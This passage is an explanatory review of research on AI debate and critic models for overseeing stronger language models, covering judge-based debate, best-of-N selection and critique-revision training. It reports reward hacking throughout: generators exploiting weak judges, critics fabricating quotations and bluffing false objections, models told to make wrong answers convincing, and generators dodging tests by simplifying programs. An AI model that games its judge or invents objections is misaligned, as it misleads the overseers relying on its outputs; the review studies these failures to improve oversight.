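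The debates themselves became worse. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the generator of misreading the question. The generator used capital letters in its replies and made accusations against the critic. The weak judge was easily swayed when it read only the critic's argument, but focused more on the mathematics when it read both sides. A reply may help, even if neither side argues honestly, because it gives the judge a reason to check a false objection.

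The researchers also tried instructing the generator to give wrong answers and make them convincing. At first it complied, though it sometimes wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training soon overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as without it. The researchers call this a mild test because a model that misleads when a prompt tells it to is easier to retrain than one that has learned to mislead without being told to.

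Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking because its choices depended on more than correctness. Requiring short, numbered steps was supposed to make solutions easier to check, but accuracy peaked lower and then declined quickly, so a readable format alone does not protect the judge.

### Selection as a substitute for training

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection to imitate them. The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results. Each problem took more than 50,000 calls to Sonnet and cost about $500.

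The method approximates the survival target directly. Each solution gets the judge's score after a critique, with more weight on the most damaging critiques if the critic is "optimised", and the generator then favours the solutions with the highest scores. If a pool contains N outputs and the selection keeps the best of n random draws, the output ranked r from the bottom is chosen with probability

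(r / N)<sup>n</sup> − ((r − 1) / N)<sup>n</sup>

With 50 outputs and ten random draws, the top output has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% if one output were chosen at random. Researchers can raise the number of draws, n, separately for the generator and the critic. Such separate control is hard in a training run where the two learn together.

The main experiment covered 28 problems of three kinds: programming contests, puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 (which ask for the rule that turns one coloured grid into another), and proofs in the formal language Lean. Sonnet could solve each problem some of the time, but no more than about 60% of the time. Selection using the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on the grid puzzles. But on the programming problems, accuracy fell as the judge's approval rose, so even this mild selection was enough to exploit the judge.

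Adding a critic mostly corrected this problem, lowering the judge's approval and raising accuracy on both the programs and the proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference on any of the three tasks. Letting the generator reply helped on programs and puzzles, but on proofs it lowered accuracy and raised the judge's approval. A confident defence may have persuaded the judge to accept invalid proofs, although Arcadia Alignment does not establish the cause.

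To check whether the critic helped only by adding more text, the researchers also gave the generator a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean proofs.

#### A wrong critique of a wrong program

Although selecting better critiques made no clear difference on average, it helped on some programming problems. In one, a random walker starts at the centre of a tree with N arms of length M, and the program must compute the expected number of steps until the walker has visited every point. The generator guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1) because it matched the one example it had checked. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases and wrongly concluded that the formula fitted all of them. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right.

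A stronger critique used the case of two arms of length 1, where the formula gives 6, and gave the true answer as 4. The judge's estimate dropped to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The program does fail in this case, but the critique's answer is also wrong. The true answer is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach the first end, one to return, and three more on average to reach the other end.

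The generator deserved to lose this exchange, so the reward was correct, but the judge accepted a figure that a short calculation would have disproved. A critic trained on such verdicts would learn to produce specific numbers that look like counterexamples, and it could do the same against a correct program. Where an outside program can check counterexamples, requiring it to confirm each one would remove this incentive.

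### When a weak judge can use a critic

How much a critic helps depends on what the judge does with the criticism. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this without any training in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A stronger model wrote an answer, another copy of that model decided whether to agree with it, and a weaker model from the same company gave the verdict. The pairs included Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro.

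The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for correct and wrong answers. The F1 score for correct answers combines the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right with the share of correct answers it recognises. If 60.8% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything has 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.38, because it never identifies a wrong answer.

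In the original experiments, adding a critic raised macro-F1 by about 14 to 16 points on three of five pairs, compared with letting the generator defend its answer unopposed. For one of these three pairs, a simpler judge prompt cut the gain to about 7 points. The critic helped mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers, without making it reject many more correct ones.

The choice of comparison matters, because an unopposed defence can mislead the judge. A later account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds mathematics problems and also gives scores for a judge that saw only the answer:

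| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
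| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly outperformed a judge that saw only the answer in four of the eight rows. With gpt-oss on mathematics, full debate scored 0.746, well above the 0.682 for an unopposed defence. But the judge scored 0.750 when it read the answer alone, so the critic only offset the drop in score caused by the generator's defence.

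In the original experiments, a single critique worked about as well as a full debate. The two produced the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time on the pairs where the critic helped. A reply did help in the weakened-judge runs, where training had taught the critic to bluff.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The two pairs that did not benefit in the original experiments met neither condition, so we cannot tell from the data how much each one matters. The rule rests on only five pairs, so it is more a reasonable hypothesis than an established result.

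In two programming examples from Elasky and colleagues, the critic raised a correct objection, but the judge accepted only one of them. One task was to build a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to s. The program rejected only totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge missed this error. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program. In the other task, the critic objected that the program failed for n = 0. The judge dismissed the objection, wrongly claiming that the program handled this case separately.

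The judges that benefited also tended to trust the critic too much. For the strongest Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Part of this drop was probably because critics make mistakes on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the judging was probably "rubber stamping", even though they told the judge to check both sides.

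Trusting the critic does little harm when the critic is honest and usually right. In these experiments, the critic was free to agree with the generator and got no reward for winning. One commenter objected that this made the method a more elaborate grading system rather than adversarial debate. The critic in the DeepMind experiment also conceded often at first, but stopped once it was trained to win. A judge that relies on an untrained critic may therefore do well early in training and badly later.

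### Must the critic be trained too?

The two teams that varied the critic's training reached opposite conclusions. Kenton and colleagues report that in preliminary runs, critics with frozen parameters did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes worse. They conclude that training the critic alongside the generator is essential. Arcadia Alignment found that an untrained critic provided most of the benefit. Leaving the critic untrained saves compute, and a critic that is not trained to win has no opportunity to learn how to hack the judge.

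The most likely explanation is that training applies more optimisation pressure than best-of-N selection, which can only choose among answers the generator already writes. If a trick appears in one of every 1,000 ordinary answers, a pool of 50 will contain it only about 5% of the time. In training, a single success makes the trick more likely in later answers, including answers to other problems. This is how the imitation of the judge spread to almost every solution. A fixed critic that misses a new trick will keep missing it, while a critic in training can learn to point it out.

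Tricks that fool the judge may also transfer to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, reward hacking appeared sooner, and the model's gains in mathematics carried over less well to new problems. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. Best-of-N selection treats each problem separately, so it cannot reproduce this effect.

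The untrained critic in the selection experiment also had the advantage that its score for each solution was averaged over many critiques, which removes much of the noise in any single one. A follow-up analysis in the comments found that this averaging had a large effect, while picking the harshest critiques mattered little except on programming problems with a reply. A training run that uses one critique per solution doesn't get this benefit. Developers might therefore gain more from averaging several ordinary critiques than from using one highly trained critic, at least early in training.

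The critics' prompts may matter too. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede. In the DeepMind experiment, the default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and before training it often conceded. If the fixed critics had the same prompt, they would have kept conceding. The models and tasks also differed. Sonnet 4.6 wrote its critiques without private reasoning, so it sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real one, which could make the judge suspicious. Training or selection might help more with a critic that can reason before it writes.

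Neither result settles the question. Kenton and colleagues mention fixed critics in one sentence and give no figures. Arcadia Alignment used few problems, and its estimates became noisier as selection increased, so it could have missed a small benefit from better critics. The evidence is consistent with an ordinary critic being enough for light optimisation and a trained one becoming necessary as the generator finds new tricks. Researchers could test this by repeating the same long training run with a fixed critic that never concedes, with an average of several fixed critics, and with a critic that learns.

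### Did the solutions become harder to follow?

These experiments scored solutions by whether the final answer, grid, program or proof was correct. None measured whether solutions became harder to read or their errors harder to find. Accuracy rose under debate, so the generator did not succeed through obfuscation alone, but its solutions could have become more obscure as well as more accurate.

The judge's MCC gives some indirect evidence of whether wrong solutions became harder to expose. If they had become much harder to expose, the judge should have accepted more of them, and its verdicts would have become less accurate. With the normal judge and a critic, this did not happen for a long time. But that judge could solve many of the problems itself, so it might have reached the right verdict without following the solution. The weakened judge had to rely more on the text, and its verdicts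 did get worse, though the critic's bluffs could just as easily have caused this as unclear solutions.

The incentives also conflicted. Kenton and colleagues prompted the generator for "exceptionally legible" reasoning, and the critic could win by pointing out skipped steps, which should favour complete explanations. But they had told the judge to decide by the final answer alone, so a clear explanation mattered only if it affected the judge's decision. They report that the generator was still taking shortcuts late in training.

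Three of the five transcripts in the paper's appendix come from debates with ordinary prompts, and none of the three looks deliberately obscure. In one, from 60% of the way through training, the generator defines each quantity, solves the equation, and substitutes both solutions back into the problem. In another, from 35%, it confirms its result by a second method. The third, from 65%, is the minimisation problem with the unreachable bound, which is denser but still clear enough for the critic to find the faulty step.

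These transcripts are weak evidence because the researchers chose them to illustrate how the critic and judge behaved. They are also about different problems, so they cannot show how the generator's style changed during training. Competition problems have fairly short solutions, which leave little room for an error that no critic can feasibly find.

In pilot debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer through illogical steps. The same thing happened on olympiad problems from the previous few months, which they collected to rule out memorised answers. If the judge rewards only the final answer, a critic who exposes a nonsensical step in such a solution should lose, even though the flaw is real. Elasky and colleagues propose grading solutions with a rubric instead, so that each part of the reasoning becomes a claim that the critic can challenge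 and the judge can check.

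## Critics that propose revisions or must prove their objections

A critic that earns its reward by persuading a judge can learn to bluff, as the critics in the debate experiments did. Revision methods instead have the generator rewrite its answer after reading the critique, and reward the critic if the new version is better. This reward comes close to measuring the improvement gap. Other methods require the critic to name a specific error and use a separate check to decide whether the error is real. With either approach, the generator could still learn to write answers that are hard to revise, or the critic could learn to invent faults.

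### Rewarding the critic for a better second draft

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained critics for programming problems with a method called CTRL. A generator writes a program. The critic describes its strengths and weaknesses, suggests changes and judges whether it is correct. The generator then writes a new program, and the critic receives a reward of 1 if the new program passes all of the problem's test cases and 0 otherwise.

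This reward depends only on the new program, but in practice it favors critiques that lead to more improvement over the first program. Training compares several critiques of the same first program, so a critique gets a positive score only if its revision is better than the group's average. Suppose the first program works, and one of eight critiques causes the generator to break it. That critique scores about −2.65, and the other seven score about +0.38 each.

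The critic and the generator both started as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. Before reinforcement learning, the critic trained on critiques that Qwen2.5-Coder had written with access to test results. The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, as percentages of all attempts.

| Critic | Solved after revision | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
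| None | 7.9% | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Trained on examples | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| CTRL, one revision | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| CTRL, five revisions | 16.2% | 9.2% | 0.9% |

The critic trained only on examples led the generator to break almost two in five working programs. Reinforcement learning cut this to about one in nine. The finished critic also helped GPT-4o, which is better at programming than the model used in the critic's training, raising its success rate from 20.6% to 25.5% over five revisions. On LiveCodeBench, another set of problems, the finished critic helped GPT-4o slightly less than the untrained critic did.

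The generator's parameters stayed fixed, so it could not become harder to revise. But the critic could have invented faults, because the reward does not depend on whether a critique is true. A false objection earns a reward of 1 if it leads the generator to revise its answer to a correct solution.

### Helpful critics that are poor judges

A critic can become better at prompting repairs without becoming better at telling which answers need them. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found this problem when they trained a small model to criticise solutions to school mathematics problems. They tried three rewards based on the revised answer:

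- 1 if the revised answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.
- The change in correctness, which is 1 for a repair, −1 for breaking a correct answer and 0 for no change.
- 1 for a repair, 0.2 for leaving a correct answer correct, and 0 if the final answer is wrong.

The rewards for final correctness and for the change in correctness produced overly cautious critics, which protected correct answers but repaired few wrong ones. The reward that favored repairs produced aggressive critics, which repaired more answers but also risked making more correct ones wrong. Each critic became better at recognising either correct answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other kind.

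A short calculation shows why extra pay for repairs encourages false alarms. Let p be the critic's estimate of the probability that an answer is already correct. Suppose that an objection leads to a repair in 20% of cases when the answer is wrong, and breaks the answer in 30% of cases when it is correct. Compared with staying silent, the average gain from objecting is

0.2 × (1 − p) − 0.3 × p × w

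where w is the reward lost by breaking a correct answer. With w = 1, objecting pays only if p is below 40%. With w = 0.2, it pays whenever p is below 77%, so the critic does best by objecting to many answers that it considers probably correct.

Xi and colleagues solved much of this problem by training the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward of 1 whenever it correctly judges whether the original answer is right. In the second, it is rewarded for the correctness of the revised answer, with a smaller reward for accurate verdicts and a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model. On the MATH benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter generator solved 36.9% of problems alone, 46.1% with a CTRL critic and 48.6% with the two-stage critic. The CTRL critic's verdicts were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 82.8% for the two-stage critic. A larger model gained 12 points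 on school mathematics but only 2.4 on the multiple-choice algebra problems in AQuA.

The verdict reward requires known answers. It discourages critics from objecting to correct work, but not from giving false reasons for rejecting wrong work. The generator stayed fixed in these experiments too, so they don't show whether a generator's outputs would become harder to revise.

### Weak critics for stronger models

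A person who cannot solve a problem may still notice that an answer ignores one of the problem's conditions. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether weak models can help stronger ones in this way. They paired the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 with a critic from the same family about a quarter of its size. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Phi-4's success rate rose from 61.6% to 72.1% when it revised its answers using the critiques. On graduate-level science questions, its success rate rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

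Bad critiques made results worse. In one condition, the researchers looked for a critique that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one and reused it for other attempts at the same question. With four attempts at each science question, Phi-4 found the right answer at least once on 68.2% of questions, compared with 74.8% without critiques.

To make the improvement last, Jin and colleagues trained the strong model to answer as if it had read a useful critique. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique was relevant and useful as guidance. The strong model then processed its original answer with and without the critique, and training moved the token probabilities it produced without the critique closer to those it produced with the critique. The critic received no reward, so it had no incentive to invent faults, and the filter was meant to remove harmful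 advice.

This training raised Phi-4's average score on IFEval from 61.6% to 68.7%. In the science experiment, which used a smaller pair of models, accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell back to 39.3% by the last round, so developers would need a way to tell when to stop training. The filter also depends on whether the revised answer is correct, so the method still needs ground truth, although a weak supervisor doesn't have to judge whole answers.

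### A critic matched to its generator

Stories and research reports have no answer key, so a critic's reward for these tasks has to depend on a judgment of the revision. That judgment can mislead, because a capable generator may improve its draft while ignoring the critique. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward called TAIScore to separate such improvements from those the critique prompted. A judge model reads the instruction, first draft, critique and revision together. It rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the generator followed it, whether the targeted part improved, and whether the result remains faithful to the instruction. Its overall score, from 1 to 10, becomes the critic's reward.

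The generator trains separately, on pairs in which the revision is better than the first draft. Another comparison, made without seeing the critique, selects these pairs. The training makes answers like the revision more likely and answers like the draft less likely. In the full version of the method, the critic and generator take turns training for three rounds.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B as both generator and critic. The table gives the generator's scores on WritingBench, a test of varied writing tasks, after training on revisions from each kind of critic.

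| Critic that guided the revisions | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.3 |
| Untrained model with 120 billion parameters | 75.4 |
| Trained on the quality of the critique alone | 75.2 |
| Trained on the improvement in the revision | 75.6 |
| Trained with TAIScore | 76.0 |
| TAIScore, critic and generator taking turns | 76.7 |

Most of the gain came from training on revisions at all, and the choice of critic made a smaller difference. The content of the critiques also mattered. Before any generator training, revising with a TAIScore critique raised the average score by 2.8 points, compared with 1.0 for revising without a critique and 0.6 for revising with a critique written for a different example. Jin and colleagues compared revised answers with first attempts but not with revisions made without a critique, so some of their improvement may have come from giving the strong model a second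 try.

A critic was most useful to the model it was trained with. A critic trained with a small Llama model raised Qwen3-8B's score by 2.3 points, while one trained with Qwen3-8B itself raised it by 3.6. In preliminary tests, the judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but the resulting revisions were little better on average.

Without ground truth, the judge decides what counts as a "real weakness". A critic could learn to object that every story lacks sensory detail if the judge usually prefers stories with more of it. Kim and colleagues checked the reward with a judge from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, which chose the same best critique for 89.5% of prompts. This agreement makes it less likely that the reward reflects a quirk of one judge, but the two judges could share a preference. Better evidence comes from three student raters, who preferred the TAIScore-trained model's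 writing to the original model's on 42 of 50 prompts. But they saw only the finished answers, so their preferences don't show whether the critic's objections were true.

### Learning when to ignore an objection

If critics sometimes invent faults, a generator has to learn when to keep its original answer. *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (Yu, Imani and colleagues, 2026) makes this decision part of the training game. The generator fills in one line of a US tax return, and the critic either stays silent or objects with a claim, an argument and evidence. If the critic objects, the generator writes a possible replacement and chooses which of the two values to submit.

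Known answers determine all the rewards. The critic earns 1 for objecting to a wrong entry or staying silent about a correct one. The generator earns 1 if the value it chooses is correct. For each decision, training compares the reward for the option taken with the reward for the alternative, so a single entry can show that an objection was a mistake or that a revision would have helped.

Accuracy rose from 41% to 53% with a 4-billion-parameter model and from 53% to 57% with an 8-billion-parameter model. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no critic, reached 52% and 55%, so the game added only one or two percentage points.

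For the larger model, the critic objected to about 27% of entries, and roughly half of those were already correct. The generator kept its original value for nearly all of the correct ones, so false objections did little harm. But successful repairs added very little, because entries that were correct from the start accounted for about 56 of the 57 points of accuracy. Another 30% of all entries were wrong, but the critic did not object to them.

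The reward penalises false alarms but does not depend on the critic's reasons, so an objection to a wrong entry earns 1 even if the critic invented the evidence. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that the generator could learn to make mistakes and then repair them, unless the reward includes a penalty for relying on revision.

### Revisions as training data

None of these five revision methods rewards the generator for answers that leave as little room for improvement as possible, so that goal remains untested here. Xie et al. and Xi et al. keep the generator fixed, Jin et al. and Kim et al. use critiques or revisions as training data, and Yu et al. reward the generator for choosing the correct value.

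A reward for a small gap would give the highest possible score to an opaque draft that no critic can improve, like the answer about the drug trial. Kim and colleagues' scheme, which trains on revisions, would give such a draft no direct reward, because it would produce no preferred revision and so no training pair. If a critic did manage to clarify an opaque draft, the original would serve as the example to avoid.

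This approach may still narrow the gap as a side effect, because the generator learns to include in its first draft what critics used to make it add. If a stronger outside critic can still improve drafts from later in training as much as earlier ones, the generator has learned little beyond the training critic's preferences. The approach's weakness is that drafts nobody can improve drop out of training whether they are excellent or impenetrable, so training doesn't discourage impenetrable drafts.

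### Objections that a validator has to confirm

*RLAC*, the method behind the biography results described earlier, does reward the generator when criticism fails, but only if an external validator rejects the critic's objection. The critic produces several objections to each answer, and the validator's checks are used to train it too. Training makes it more likely to raise objections like those the validator confirmed and less likely to invent faults, even convincing ones.

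For programming, the critic in *RLAC* proposes a test case that it predicts the program will fail. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method raised the average score across several programming benchmarks slightly, from 55.1 to 56.6. A rival method that ran a full set of tests on every program reached 55.9. The rival used about 22,000 problems and 7.9 million test runs, compared with 2,000 problems and 192,000 runs for *RLAC*.

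The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Random validator verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

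With random verdicts, the model ended up slightly worse than before, so the game doesn't help without reliable validation. Training against the frozen critic gave the highest share of correct facts, but partly because the generator wrote fewer facts, both correct and incorrect.

The same weakness appeared in programming. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42% to 34%. Its tests became minor variations on earlier ones, and the generator avoided them by simplifying its programs instead of fixing the bugs. The trained critic's share stayed above 39%. This supports Kenton and colleagues' view that a critic needs to keep learning as the generator improves. It also suggests that continued training is safe when the critic gets no reward for bluffing, which is why the *RLAC* critic could train for many rounds without learning to bluff.

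### Proofs that include their own review

A validator is harder to build for mathematical proofs in ordinary language, since no database or test suite can show whether a step follows. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to check such proofs. This critic, which they call a verifier, describes any faults in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is generally sound but has small errors or omitted details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a severe gap. The generator must still prove any published result it cites.

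The verifier at first earned its reward by matching the scores of human experts:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This left the same loophole as in the tax experiment. A verifier that gave a flawed proof the right score could earn full reward even if the faults it described did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's reviews and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so inventing faults lowered the reward.

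The average grade of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores did not become less accurate. However, the meta-verifier that gave those grades also supplied the reward, so part of the increase may reflect reviews that suit the meta-verifier. New grades from experts would be stronger evidence that the faults the reviews identified were real.

The proof writer also has to review its own work. Its reward is

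0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its self-assigned score × quality of its self-review

provided that the output follows the required format. If the verifier scores the proof correctly, a proof with a fatal error earns nothing when the generator calls it complete, but up to 0.24 when the generator describes the error honestly. A proof with small gaps earns up to 0.62 with an honest review and at most 0.50 if the generator claims it is perfect. Only a complete proof with an accurate review earns 1. The generator therefore gains by finding faults and fixing them before it answers, and by admitting those it cannot fix.

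Of these methods, this one comes closest to rewarding work in which a critic finds no fault. The generator is prompted to keep refining its solution until it can make no further progress. For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times. It then revises the best ones in up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 reviews. Human experts graded the final proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 reviews. On the others, the model could usually identify what was wrong with its attempt.

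These results are good evidence that surviving criticism can indicate quality when the critic is strong and the standard requires complete explanations. The penalty for omitted steps also discourages one common form of obfuscation. But competition problems have well-defined standards of proof, and 24 problems are too few to show how often a flawed proof would pass.

### Where outside checks run out

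External validation of a critic's objections can remove the incentive to invent faults, as long as the validator checks the stated error and not just the verdict. It does much less to stop a generator from becoming hard to criticise, because the validator examines only the objections that the critic raises.

The *RLAC* reward favours answers with fewer claims. Suppose each claim in a biography has a 2% chance of being wrong and the critic finds every error. A biography with 12 claims then earns the reward 78% of the time, but one with 24 claims earns it only 62% of the time, although the claims are equally accurate. In the experiments, the instruction to write eight sentences limited this effect, and the biographies gained correct facts when the critic was trained. A task without a fixed length would need a separate reward for completeness, or the generator could avoid criticism by writing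 brief or vague answers.

Claims that the validator cannot check create another problem. A validator that relies on Wikipedia, for example, may be unable to check whether a scientist's colleagues found her generous. If the validator lets such claims pass, the generator can replace checkable facts with flattering descriptions. If it counts them as errors, the critic can win by pointing them out, and the generator learns to omit true but undocumented information. The right choice depends on the purpose of the text. Counting such claims as errors makes sense for a medical summary, but it would exclude much of what belongs in a memoir.

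During the last two rounds of training DeepSeek's verifier, an automated procedure replaced human graders. It reviewed each new proof many times and used further reviews to confirm any faults. A proof with no confirmed or suspected faults was labeled "correct", and the verifier trained on that label. Shao and colleagues report that the automated labels agreed well with expert judgments. But if every review misses the same subtle flaw, this procedure teaches the verifier to accept it.

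More reviews help only with errors the verifier sometimes detects. If each review has an independent 5% chance of catching an error, 64 reviews will all miss it about 4% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they will all miss it 53% of the time. The generator and verifier are also likely to share blind spots, because each round of generator training starts from the current verifier. Proof assistants such as Lean avoid this problem by checking every step mechanically, but the whole argument must be written in a formal language, which is rarely possible outside mathematics and some kinds of software.
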